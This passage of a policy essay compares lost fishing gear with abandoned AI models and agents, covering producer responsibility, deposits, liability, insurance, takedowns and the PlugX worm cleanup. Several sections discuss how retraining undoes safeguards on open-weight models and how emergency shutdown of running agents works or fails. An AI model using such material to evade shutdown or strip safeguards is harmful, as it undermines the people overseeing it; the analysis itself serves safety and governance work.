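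*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports experiments in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without material relevant to biological weapons. They then tried to add the knowledge back by training the models further on such text. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added afterwards could withstand, and it did not reduce the models' other abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might make up for some of what its model lacked.

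Two later papers try to remove knowledge more precisely. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) steered dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the network during training, then deleted that part. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of making a finished model forget. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases about medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, from the training data. Their largest filtered model was as weak on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

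These results show how much retraining a safeguard survived in a particular test, and a determined person can retrain a model further. The 300 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* are few by commercial standards. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) also found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, that small changes in how they retrained models could defeat safeguards that had looked durable in their inventors' own tests.

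A model's filter protects less as the model ages, whereas a pot with rot cord gets safer as the cord weakens each week. The filtered model stays the same, but computing gets cheaper and retraining methods improve, so undoing the filter costs less each year. A developer who wants the protection to last ten years has to allow for that before release.

Filtering also covers only dangers the developer thought of. It would not have helped with Alpha, the hypothetical model whose bad advice about one drug came to light after its developer had closed. Cybersecurity teams complain that filtering removes too much, since a model that knows less about attacks is also less useful for defending against them. Both defenders and attackers can retrain the model for their own purposes.

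## Making producers pay for what they release

A net maker earns nothing extra for a net that rots on the seabed, and a developer that filters its training data gives up some of what it could sell. Producers would be more likely to choose safer designs if they paid for some of the harm their products caused later. The EU applies a limited version of this idea to fishing gear through extended producer responsibility (EPR), which its member states had to introduce by the end of 2024.

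### Who pays for old fishing gear

*Directive (EU) 2019/904 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) treats a business as a producer if it is the first to supply a piece of plastic fishing gear in an EU country, whether it made the gear or imported it. A foreign company that sells directly to users there also counts. This gives each country a business it can charge, even for a net made on another continent.

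The definition excludes people who fish. *Fishing gear's place amongst single-use plastics*, from the UK seafood industry body Seafish, notes that the definition also excludes "artisanal" net makers, and that the directive never specifies who they are.

Producers pay to collect, transport and treat old gear once somebody delivers it to a port or an equivalent collection point. They also pay for campaigns that tell fishers where to take it.

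In Sweden, a company must belong to a producer organisation before it can sell gear. The organisations that already handled tyres and packaging didn't want fishing gear, so the tackle trade set up its own, Fiskekretsen. Bengtsson, who works for a tackle wholesaler, says in *Swedish tackle firms urged to take responsibility* that a member pays 6,000 kronor (about €520) a year plus 10 kronor for each kilogram it sells. Fiskekretsen uses the money to pay municipalities to collect the gear and a recycling company to treat it. Bengtsson calls the arrangement "a very uncertain case of doing business", because nobody knew how much gear would come back.

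Denmark divides the work among producers as well as the cost. The Danish producer register, DPA, allocates waste from commercial fishing gear to producers according to their market shares (DPA, *Årsrapport 2025*, 2026). If a producer's ports deliver less than expected, DPA makes up the difference in a later allocation (DPA, 2024).

When producers share costs based on their current sales, nobody has to find the original seller. If a trawl comes back ten years after its sale and the seller has closed, the companies still in business pay. The same arrangement could be useful for AI models whose developers have disappeared.

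However, charging by weight does little to improve design, because a producer pays the same fee for a net that rots as for a nylon net of the same weight. Under EU waste law, producer organisations should vary their fees, where possible, according to how durable and recyclable a product is.

### What the schemes have collected

Most of the available figures are from the years just before producers took over, so they provide a baseline for the schemes but don't measure their results.

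| | Sold (tonnes) | Collected (tonnes) | Collected as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU countries that reported, 2022 | 22,900 | 7,500 | 33% |
| Ireland, 2022 | 2,618 | 692 | 26% |
| Sweden, 2022 sales and 2023 collection | 1,084 | 206 | 19% |
| Denmark, 2024 | 302 | 393 | 130% |

The EU figures come from the European Commission's *Member States' reporting on single-use plastic (SUP) items and on fishing gear* (2026), which warns that many countries surveyed only large ports and companies. The report also compares what 20 countries collected with what 23 sold. The Irish and Swedish figures come from *End-of-life fishing gear management under extended producer responsibility*, by Costa Domech, Clifford and colleagues, and the Danish ones from DPA.

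Denmark's 130 per cent shows why this measure can mislead. Gear collected this year may be ten years old, so a country could meet its target by collecting old gear from sheds even if fishers lost every new net. Costa Domech and colleagues report that Ireland's stockpile of old gear may exceed a year's sales. Targets are also low. Sweden wants to collect 20 per cent of annual sales by 2027, barely more than it collected before the scheme began.

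Early results from the schemes are thin. Re:Fish's *Cooperative framework and recommendations for collection and recycling of fishing gear* (2026), from a Baltic project on lost gear, gives a figure of 56 tonnes for recreational gear in Sweden. In Estonia, the ten or so companies that sell gear had set up no public containers by January 2026, although they take gear back from their own customers. The project's bins around one Estonian bay collected 0.8 tonnes in 2025. Denmark expects 300 to 600 tonnes a year, according to Nordsøposten, a local news outlet.

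Iceland doesn't use EPR for fishing gear. There is no fee on new gear, and the fishing companies' association organises and pays for collection instead. In 2023 it collected about 2,100 tonnes at 14 ports, more than a quarter of what the 20 EU countries reported for 2022. The comparison isn't quite fair because Iceland has a large industrial fleet, but it suggests that the people who use the gear can run a scheme at least as well as the people who sell it.

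### Gear left at sea

Under the same directive, makers of cigarette filters, balloons and wet wipes have to pay for cleaning up litter from their products, but makers of fishing gear do not. If a diver brings up a ghost net and delivers it to a port, the net counts as waste gear and producers should pay to treat it, but the directive doesn't make them pay for the boat or the diver. Re:Fish's *Recommendations of actions needed for retailers and producers alike* (2026) lists ghost nets from retrieval campaigns among the problems Estonia still has to solve.

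A lost net even saves the scheme money. At the Swedish rate, the seller of a 20-kilogram net pays Fiskekretsen 200 kronor. Fiskekretsen has to pay for collecting and treating the net if it comes back, but keeps the full fee if the net stays on the seabed. The fisher's only benefit from returning the net is free disposal.

### Deposits

A deposit gives the fisher a reason to bring gear back. South Korea introduced one for traps in January 2024 and planned to add gillnets and aquaculture floats in 2026. The buyer pays a deposit on each new trap and gets it back by returning the old one to an approved collection point.

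Suppose bringing a worn-out crab pot ashore costs the crew $4 in time and deck space. The crew would save that $4 by dumping the pot, but with a $10 deposit refunded on return, it would be $6 better off bringing the pot back.

Lost pots are harder. Suppose a search costs $30 and has a 40 per cent chance of finding a pot that is still worth $50. On average the search recovers $20 without the deposit and $24 with it, so the crew still won't go. In general, a search pays only if

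p × (V + D) > S

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the pot, D is the deposit and S is the cost of searching. Here the deposit would have to be more than $25.

So a modest deposit works much better against dumping than against accidental loss, though it still makes losses more expensive. The boat in the earlier example, which loses 222 pots a year, would forfeit $2,220, which the scheme could spend on retrieval. No official has to work out whether the crew was careless, because the crew has already paid. Reporting a loss also costs the crew nothing extra, whereas under a system of fines it would.

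Evidence on deposits for other products is encouraging. The Commission found that by 2022, 12 European countries had already reached the EU's 2025 target for collecting plastic bottles, and ten of them used deposits. But people empty a bottle within days and usually pass a shop soon afterwards, while a net may spend years at sea. The size of the reward also matters. A Finnish tackle shop in the Re:Fish trials offered a 10 per cent discount to anyone who brought in an old net, and received only one.

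Operators of a deposit scheme also need a way to identify the gear it covers, or people will claim refunds on old or foreign pots that nobody paid a deposit on. The European Commission lists support for deposit and buy-back schemes among the benefits of marking gear. The Environmental Investigation Agency suggests including such schemes in fishing licences, which would at least link each refund to a known vessel.

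### Who is the producer of an agent or a model?

A net usually has one maker and one first sale in a country, whereas an AI product may pass through several parties, each of which can change what it does. The judgements in this table are inferences from the comparison.

| | Could it prevent harm? | Could it pay? | Could a victim find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Before release, yes; after releasing weights, very little | Often, but some are volunteers or have closed | Usually |
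| Fine-tuner | Yes, for dangers it adds or safeguards it removes | Often not | Only if someone can trace the model |
| Agent builder | Yes, through default permissions and expiry dates | Varies widely | Usually |
| Deployer | Yes, more than anyone else while it is paying attention | Companies usually can; individuals may not | Often not, once the agent is an orphan |
| Host | It can stop an agent but may not know what the agent does | Usually | Yes, if the agent runs on a rented machine |

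Deployers should pay for orphaned agents, but they have to pay before they disappear. The host is well placed to collect the money because it already bills them. Charging the base developer would achieve little. Whoever trained the model in Priya's invoice agent could not have known that she would change jobs, just as a net maker cannot stop a skipper from fishing in a shipping lane.

When a model is no longer maintained, the best party for an injured customer to pursue is the company that sells a product built on it, because that company chose the model, earns money from it and can be found. The base developer should still be liable for flaws that reasonable testing would have found before release, and a fine-tuner should be liable for flaws it introduced.

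EPR for fishing gear avoids most of these arguments because it covers a modest and fairly predictable cost. Treating a tonne of old netting costs roughly the same whoever lost it. Shutting down an orphaned agent may cost almost nothing, but the harm it does beforehand could range from a loss of a few dollars to a ruined business, so liability and insurance are more relevant to agents than a standard fee like one charged per kilogram of gear.

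### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although a court can presume some of this when the technical evidence is too complex.

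The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and its preamble names developers of AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the product probably wasn't defective when it went on sale. That defence fails if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The directive doesn't itself require anyone to supply updates and leaves that to other laws, such as those on support periods.

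Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. If the original manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can pursue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. If there is neither, a distributor may be liable if it can't name its supplier within a month. As with EPR, the aim is to ensure that someone can be held responsible.

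Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer created or supplied it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in it.

Suppose Alpha's bad advice about a drug injures a patient. If a company sold the patient a health app built on Alpha, the patient can claim compensation from that company, even though the company downloaded Alpha for free and Alpha's developer has closed. If the patient was using the hobbyist's free version on a laptop, they probably have nobody to sue under the directive.

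Even the claim against the app company could fail. The directive does not treat information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. Courts have yet to settle whether AI-generated advice is more like a newspaper column or a faulty medical device.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim. A supplier that Priya's agent failed to pay would get nothing under it, and neither would Shambaugh for damage to his reputation alone. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market, but a file of weights can last much longer.

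A deployer that merely forgets about an agent isn't its manufacturer, so victims would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made those cases easier for victims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have done little for people who couldn't identify anyone to sue.

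### The AI Act and open models

The AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not compensate victims. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited use, or fall under transparency rules such as those for chatbots and deepfakes.

Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. An open model is exempt from this requirement if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. Its developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

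The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open.

In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that developers who charge for a model can't use the open-source exemption, and that fine-tuners take on the duties of a general-purpose model's developer only if they use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few fine-tuners come close to that threshold, so most people who change an open model have no duties under these rules, even if they remove its safeguards.

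A developer can also stop maintaining its model without losing the open-source exemption.

### Bonds

The economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed environmental assurance bonds in 1990. A company would deposit enough money to cover the worst damage its project might plausibly cause, and would get the money back as it showed that the damage had not happened. Many governments require mining companies to post similar bonds, which pay for restoring the land if a company goes bankrupt.

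The idea of a bond for agents is an inference from these schemes and from fishing deposits. For example, a host could take a $200 deposit before starting an agent and return it when the deployer shuts the agent down properly or hands it to a named successor. If the deployer stopped responding, the host would use the deposit to look for an owner and close the account safely.

That would cover an orderly shutdown but not serious harm. The agent that scanned internet addresses ran up a bill of $6,531 in about a day, more than 30 times the bond. An employee may also ignore a bond that the company paid, because the refund goes to the company. And an agent with its own money could pay the bond itself; the original Spore.fun agent had $114,072. A host would therefore need to require a responsible person as well as a payment.

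Bonds don't suit open-weight models. The developer can't recall the copies, so there is no obvious point when it should get its deposit back.

### Compulsory insurance

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a fund for damage that no policy covered. In 2020 the Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems be liable without proof of fault and be required to carry insurance. In the United States, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for requiring developers of potentially dangerous AI to carry insurance, partly because a developer can't pay compensation larger than its assets.

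Insurance works poorly for orphaned agents because the policy lapses when nobody pays the premium. A host could use this as a safeguard by requiring proof of current cover and pausing any agent whose policy had ended. The insurer would then have a reason to check that the customer still existed.

Insurers would need to be willing to sell the cover. They have no loss rate for agents, and since January 2026 many US insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general business policies. A law that required insurance before insurers could supply it would amount to a ban for some deployers. An insurer also can't do much about a model it covers once other people have the weights.

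### Shared funds

When no owner can be found, compensation has to come from someone who did not cause the harm. The new Product Liability Directive allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for cases where no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists.

A fund like Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau could compensate people harmed by an agent with no identifiable deployer. The Bureau compensates victims of uninsured drivers and untraced hit-and-run drivers. A levy on motor insurers pays for it, so insured drivers ultimately bear the cost.

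Hosts and companies that sell access to models could pay into a fund according to their revenue, much as Danish gear producers divide the work by market share. Careful companies would subsidise careless ones, as they do in Denmark. The fund could reduce this unfairness by reclaiming money from any owner who was later found, and by charging more to hosts that don't check who their customers are.

Charging for open models would be harder. Their developers may have no revenue, and download counts are a poor guide to use. A levy on companies that sell products or computing based on those models would raise money from businesses that can pay, but it would miss anyone who runs a model privately. Victims would also have to show that an AI system caused the harm, which is less obvious than when a car hits someone.

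### Would these costs discourage open releases?

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues warned that making developers liable for what others do with their models could fall hardest on open developers. A company that hosts its model can watch how people use it and block abusers, but the developer of an open model cannot do either. It may therefore decide that keeping the weights private is the only safe option. Researchers and small companies would then depend on a few large suppliers.

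Fixed costs also favour large firms. At the Swedish rates, a tackle importer that sells 100 kilograms a year pays 7,000 kronor, or 70 a kilogram. One that sells ten tonnes pays 106,000 kronor, or 10.60 a kilogram. A minimum insurance premium would likewise favour large AI developers, and a developer who gives a model away can't recover the premium by raising its price. According to Bengtsson, the tackle trade could either set up Fiskekretsen or stop selling tackle. Fiskekretsen now has 135 members, but nobody seems to have counted the sellers who stopped.

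One reply is to exempt small developers. Denmark's register charges producers with very low sales a minimum fee of 250 kroner, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is a sensible basis for deciding who can pay but a poor guide to danger, since a small team can strip the safeguards from a powerful model. Thresholds based on training compute also become a poorer guide as training gets more efficient, because models below the line can then do what only models above it could do before.

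Another reply is to protect developers that follow good practice. In June 2025 the US senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their AI products if they published certain documents about the model and kept them up to date. An exemption for open models could require developers to provide a working address for reports of flaws, name the model theirs was built from, deposit a copy in an independent archive and announce when support ends. A volunteer could do this in a few hours. The conditions would have to be easy to check. Otherwise, large companies would comply only formally, and small ones would pay lawyers to find out whether they had complied.

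When a developer is exempt from liability for an injury, the victim bears the cost unless a fund or another company pays. Under the EU's product liability rules, the other company mostly pays, because volunteers are exempt and a business that sells a product built on their work is liable. This may still hurt open models indirectly, because a business that has to pay for a model's defects may prefer a supplier that promises to share the bill, and a large company can make that promise more easily than a volunteer can. But a model with nobody responsible for it is riskier to build on, and buyers don't currently see that risk because the model is free.

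## Retrieval and its limits

In 2008 the US Department of Commerce declared the Chesapeake Bay's blue crab industry a commercial failure, which released $30 million in disaster relief. Virginia used a small part of the money to pay crabbers to look for lost pots in winter, when the fishery was closed. They scanned the bottom with sonar, recorded where each pot lay and pulled it up. By 2014 they had removed 34,408 pots for $4.2 million, or about $122 a pot.

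Scheld and colleagues estimated that the removals increased the crab catch by 27 per cent, or 13,504 tonnes, worth $21.3 million. They couldn't observe what the catch would have been without the removals, so they used a statistical model. The model related the yearly catch in 54 fishing areas from 1994 to 2014 to the number of pots crabbers were working, the number of crabs in the bay and the number of derelict pots removed from each area. The researchers ran it with the actual removals and again with removals set to zero, and took the difference between the two predictions as the gain.

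The gain comes from working pots competing with fewer derelict pots for crabs. Each working pot caught an extra 0.22 kilograms per haul, or about one crab. The estimate excludes any benefit from sparing crabs that derelict pots would have killed, so the full gain could be larger.

The true gain could also be smaller. The programme removed only about 9 per cent of the derelict pots in Virginia's waters, and the estimate implies roughly 1,700 extra crabs for each pot removed, which is a lot for one old pot to divert. Crab numbers were recovering at the same time. The model allows for that, and 12 areas with no removals provide a comparison. But the organisers sent crabbers where they expected to find the most pots, and if crabs recovered faster in those busy areas, the estimated gain would include some of that recovery. Still, a quarter of the estimated gain would have covered the programme's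 cost.

Virginia's crabbers lose about 60,000 pots a year, roughly ten for every one the programme removed, so the programme didn't come close to clearing the bay. The location of the pots removed mattered more than their number. According to the model, removing 3,441 pots from the ten most heavily fished sites would have produced about 60 per cent of the gain.

### Norway's yearly cruises

Norway has sent out a ship to retrieve lost gear every year since the early 1980s. The Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries' *Marine litter* puts the total retrieved at 26,000 gillnets with a combined length of more than 730 kilometres. Norwegian fishers have to report lost gear, and the crew relies on the reported positions to find it.

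The 2025 cruise ran round the clock for five weeks at depths of 50 to 1,300 metres. It brought up 1,687 nets, a record for the third year in a row, according to FiskerForum's *Clean-up operation with record lost fishing gear recovery* (2025). The gear held six dead porpoises, six seals, a whale and a walrus. The directorate returned gear worth several million kroner to its owners, so retrieval doesn't have to destroy anyone's property.

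A record haul is hard to interpret because the crew may have searched better, or fishers may have reported more of their losses or lost more gear. Gjermund Langedal, who leads the expedition, thought growing trust in the reporting system was a natural explanation, but also asked why better equipment and stronger materials had not reduced losses. A year earlier the crew had retrieved 45 kilometres of nets with 20 per cent less effort than in 2023. Langedal said then that no clean-up had ever ended with so much lost gear still in the sea (FiskerForum, *Clean-up ends with new record set*). The directorate expanded the work in 2026 to deal with some of the backlog (FiskerForum, 2026).

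### Waiting for permission and a ship

South Korean officials may know exactly where illegal fishing gear is and still take months to remove it. Park (2026) studied a pilot project in 2024 and 2025 that tried to speed up removal. The project targeted Chinese-style stow nets, large bags that fishers anchor in a current so that the water carries fish into them. The ordinary procedure took more than two months, and officials had to find a suitable vessel each time.

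The pilot had its own two converted 89-ton vessels. Each agency's role, and who would unload, weigh and treat the nets, had been settled in advance. The vessels made eight trips and removed gear on four, recovering 16.5 sets of nets weighing 100.1 tons. Breakdowns, bad weather, other missions and a lack of nets to remove limited the other four trips.

An amendment to South Korea's Fisheries Act, in force since 2026, deals with the legal delay. Park points out that officials will still need ships, crews and somewhere to put the nets. The pilot's four operations are too few to show how much faster routine removal would be. The owner of illegal gear may also still be fishing with it, which is one reason to have a procedure.

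### Who pays for deep water

Virginia's crabbers worked in a bay, during a season when they could not fish for crabs. Scheld and colleagues think that finding and removing heavy gear from deep water may cost too much. Deep nets can also last the longest, so the nets that cost the most to reach may do the most harm if they are left there. According to an older report from the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries, very little grows on a net below 400 metres and the water is too calm to roll it up, so it can go on fishing for years.

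Funding is often temporary too. Virginia's programme removed 32,421 pots in its first four years, but only 1,987 in its last two, when money was short. The environmental consultancy GHD says that Canadian government programmes for retrieving gear depend on occasional funding rounds, which makes the work inconsistent.

Marine Technology News' *GHD Takes a New Approach to Tackling Ghost Gear* (2026) describes how GHD found another source of money. A client needed a permit for a project that would damage fish habitat, and had to offset the damage by improving habitat elsewhere. There were few suitable options, so GHD proposed removing ghost gear. Contractors with remotely operated underwater vehicles retrieved 147 lobster traps and about 2,725 metres of rope. The Maritime Executive's *A New Way to Pay for Ghost Gear Removal* (2026) adds that no regulations covered such a project, so GHD had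 to work with regulators as it went. The whole project took 22 months. The federal government now accepts the approach, and GHD has applied to use it again.

Offsets could provide steadier money for removing traps, but they don't reduce the total damage. At best, removing the traps makes up for what the permitted project destroys. If a public programme would have removed the same traps anyway, the sea ends up worse off. Regulators also have to decide how many lobster traps are worth a given area of lost habitat, and the method for calculating that was developed by GHD, whose client wanted the permit.

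### Why prevention comes first

Gilman and colleagues recommend first avoiding gear losses, then minimising the harm from gear that fishers do lose, then remedying what remains, and only then offsetting it. Keeping trawlers away from other boats' pots avoids losses. An escape panel reduces the harm from a lost pot, and a retrieval cruise is a remedy.

The order mostly reflects cost, since preventing a loss is usually cheaper than finding a net on the seabed and hauling it up. The Norwegian directorate has retrieved gear for four decades, yet it calls prevention "by far the most cost-effective measure". Its plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to make clean-ups at sea unnecessary in the long term, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway launches new action plan to tackle marine litter and ghost gear*.

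Changing the fishing calendar is sometimes enough to prevent gear loss. In 2024, Norway's Greenland halibut fishery had two short seasons, and many small boats crowded into deep water at once with little ability to recover lost nets. In 2025 the authorities replaced these with one long season. Some crews still rushed at the start and lost nets, but Langedal expects losses to fall significantly if the longer season continues.

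The Maldives combined prevention with quick recovery. Its pole-and-line fishery uses FADs anchored to the seabed. The share lost each year fell from 82 to 20 per cent after the government improved their design and paid fishers to retrieve any that broke loose. Gilman and colleagues do not separate the effects of the two measures.

Prevention should take priority in spending, but retrieval is still needed for nets already in the water. The comparison suggests that the case for putting prevention first is even stronger for open models. Safeguards added before release may be imperfect, but developers cannot retrieve the copies afterwards.

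### A worm without an operator

PlugX is malware that lets intruders control other people's computers. In 2020 the hacking group Mustang Panda, which the US government says China paid, released a version that copied itself onto USB drives and from there onto more computers. Each infected computer contacted a server at a fixed internet address for instructions. The worm spread so widely that the group probably could no longer manage all the infected computers and abandoned the server, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. PlugX kept running after its operators had left, though it is not an AI agent.

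In September 2023, researchers at the security company Sekoia took over the unused address for $7. They expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record. Over the next six months, more than 2.5 million internet addresses contacted their server, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. The number of computers may differ, because one computer can change its address and several can share one.

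Anyone else could have bought the address. The worm could not reliably check who was sending its commands, so a buyer could have used the infected computers to steal files or attack others. In *Unplugging PlugX*, their account of the takeover, Aimé and Meslay (2024) warn that a "dead" network of infected computers can be put back to use.

The same weakness made a clean-up possible. PlugX included a command to delete itself, and Sekoia could send that command to any infected computer that made contact. This left the worm on USB drives. The researchers also devised a method that cleaned any infected drive plugged in at the time, but it had to delete data and move the user's files. Neither method could reach computers that never went online or drives that weren't plugged in. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spread made it "nearly unstoppable".

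### Cleaning someone else's computer

Sekoia was worried about the legal implications of sending the command itself, so it gave governments the data and let them decide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm, and ten went ahead. Most of the ten used the simpler, less intrusive method. Sekoia built a website where countries could choose which networks to clean, which took only a week, but the legal side was more complicated.

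That campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, an average of about 11 per address. Some addresses probably covered several computers, but some computers may also have been reinfected by a drive that hadn't been cleaned.

In the United States, the FBI asked a court for permission. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant explains that a judge can authorise remote searches across the country when a crime has damaged computers in at least five judicial districts. Working with French police who had access to the server, the FBI obtained each infected computer's address and sent the delete command only to those in the United States. It obtained nine 14-day warrants between August 2024 and January 2025.

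The owners had not consented, and most did not know that their computers were infected. The FBI asked to delay telling them because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the worm. The FBI later notified them through their internet providers. It had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrant did not allow the FBI to read the owners' files.

The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. In December 2024 an FBI agent told the court that many US computers still had it. About 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but because IP addresses change, nobody can calculate from this count what share of infected computers the FBI cleaned.

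An orphaned agent raises the same issues of authority, consent and damage, though usually in a milder form. These are inferences from the PlugX case:

- An agent's host or the company that owns its machine can normally stop it without a warrant. The US court rule might not help with a forgotten office agent anyway, because installing one is not usually a crime that damages computers.
- Nobody wanted PlugX on their computer, but someone may depend on the agent, so it is safer to pause it first.
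- The FBI could test one command that worked the same way on every infected computer. Agents differ, so no general test could show that stopping one was safe.

Developers could give every agent an emergency shutdown command, but the agent would have to reject shutdown commands from strangers. If only the deployer could send the command, nobody could shut the agent down once the deployer had gone. A trusted registry could hold a second key that authorizes the command, but attackers would then have a reason to steal it.

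### Models and data that came back

Runway, an AI company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. A 2024 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reported that the model's page disappeared after the article's writers asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model despite concern about sexual images of children. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model and referred them to Runway, which had not replied when the article appeared. The model was still on Civitai, another site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

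Stable Diffusion v1.5 soon returned to Hugging Face as well. One copy there comes from a group called "SD v1.5 community", which has one member and describes its models as "legacy deprecated". The copy's page was last edited on 7 September 2024, and by late 2025 it showed 2.36 million downloads. Many of those may be automated, but the model was clearly still in use. ZXC172 posted another copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, which is labelled as an archive and includes a note that Runway took down the original.

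The people who re-uploaded the model may well have been within their rights. The model's licence lets anyone copy and distribute it, subject to limits on use, and Runway could not withdraw that permission by deleting a page. A developer that wanted to be able to recall a model would have to reserve that right in the licence before release, and would still have to find the copies.

Files that one hosting site deletes can reappear on another. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found some of Civitai's models of real people on Hugging Face, where users were also sharing a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

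Datasets circulate in the same way. Researchers used DukeMTMC, a collection of videos recorded on Duke University's campus, to develop systems that recognise and track people. It was taken down in June 2019 after a public backlash. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers published after that date that used the data, many of them at leading conferences. Some of the researchers may have begun work before the takedown. The count shows that the takedown was incomplete, but it doesn't measure how many other researchers stopped using the data, so the takedown may still have reduced use.

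### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose 100 lost nets each kill the same number of fish a day. Removing 90 of them prevents about 90 per cent of the deaths, and the remaining ten cannot produce more nets. If a takedown removes 90 of 100 copies of a dangerous model, anyone with one of the other ten can upload it again, and there may soon be 100 copies.

If there are n copies, and each one has the same independent probability p of being removed, the chance of removing them all is pⁿ. For 500 copies:

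| Chance of removing each copy | Copies left on average | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 0.05 | 95% |

Removing 99 per cent of lost nets would be a great success, but deleting the same share of a model's copies would achieve much less, because at least one would almost certainly remain and could be copied again.

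In practice, the chances of removing each copy are not independent. If one website held all 500, a single decision could remove them all, and the chance of success would be 99 per cent. But if one person kept a copy on a disconnected disk and refused to delete it, the chance of removing every copy would be zero. Most popular models probably have at least one such copy.

Acting quickly helps because fewer copies exist soon after release. If each copy has a 99 per cent chance of being removed, the chance of removing them all is about 90 per cent with ten copies and 61 per cent with 50. A developer that notices a serious mistake within an hour of release might still be able to remove every copy. By contrast, Runway's page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been up for almost two years when it was removed.

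### What takedowns still do

A takedown can be worthwhile even if copies survive, because it makes the model harder to find and breaks programs that download it automatically. When Runway's page disappeared, some image software that relied on it stopped working for users without a saved copy. Nair posted instructions for pointing the software to another copy. An experienced user could have fixed the problem in minutes, but someone who had never heard of the takedown might have given up or switched to a newer model.

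How much a takedown helps depends on who does the harm. In an invented example, a model has 10,000 casual users and 100 determined ones, and a takedown stops 70 per cent of the casual users but 5 per cent of the determined ones. Total harm falls by about 69 per cent if every user does equal harm, but by only 11.5 per cent if the determined users do 90 per cent of it. Takedowns therefore work better against problems such as bad medical advice, which can hurt any ordinary user, than against skilled attackers.

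Hosting sites can also block unchanged copies by their hashes, although fine-tuned versions will get through. Conferences could reject papers that use a withdrawn dataset without a good reason, which would have affected many of the 135 papers on DukeMTMC. The developer could help by leaving a notice on the old page explaining the removal. Users can't tell from an error message whether a model is dangerous, out of date or missing by accident, and some may re-upload it thinking they are rescuing it. Sometimes they are right, since researchers and existing products may still depend on it.

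### Stopping a running agent

To eliminate a model, someone has to remove every copy, but to stop a running agent it is often enough to cut off one thing it needs. Suppose an agent depends on a model provider, a host, a payment account and a login to some service. If there is a 70 per cent chance of cutting off each of the four, independently of the others, the chance of cutting off at least one is about 99 per cent (1 − 0.3⁴).

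An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own host does not need the model company, so the chance of stopping it falls to about 97 per cent. Copies have a larger effect. With 500 copies, each with its own four suppliers, the chance of stopping them all would be less than 2 per cent. But copies are likely to share a wallet or a host, so one decision could stop many of them.

These figures apply only when somebody has already found the agent and wants it stopped. Finding a forgotten office agent is usually the hardest part, as it is with nets in deep water. Stopping it may then take only a few minutes.

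PlugX was harder to stop because it ran on its victims' computers and used their electricity, so there was no customer account to close. An agent that spread in the same way would be much harder to remove than one that rents a server, and removing it might depend on court orders in dozens of countries.
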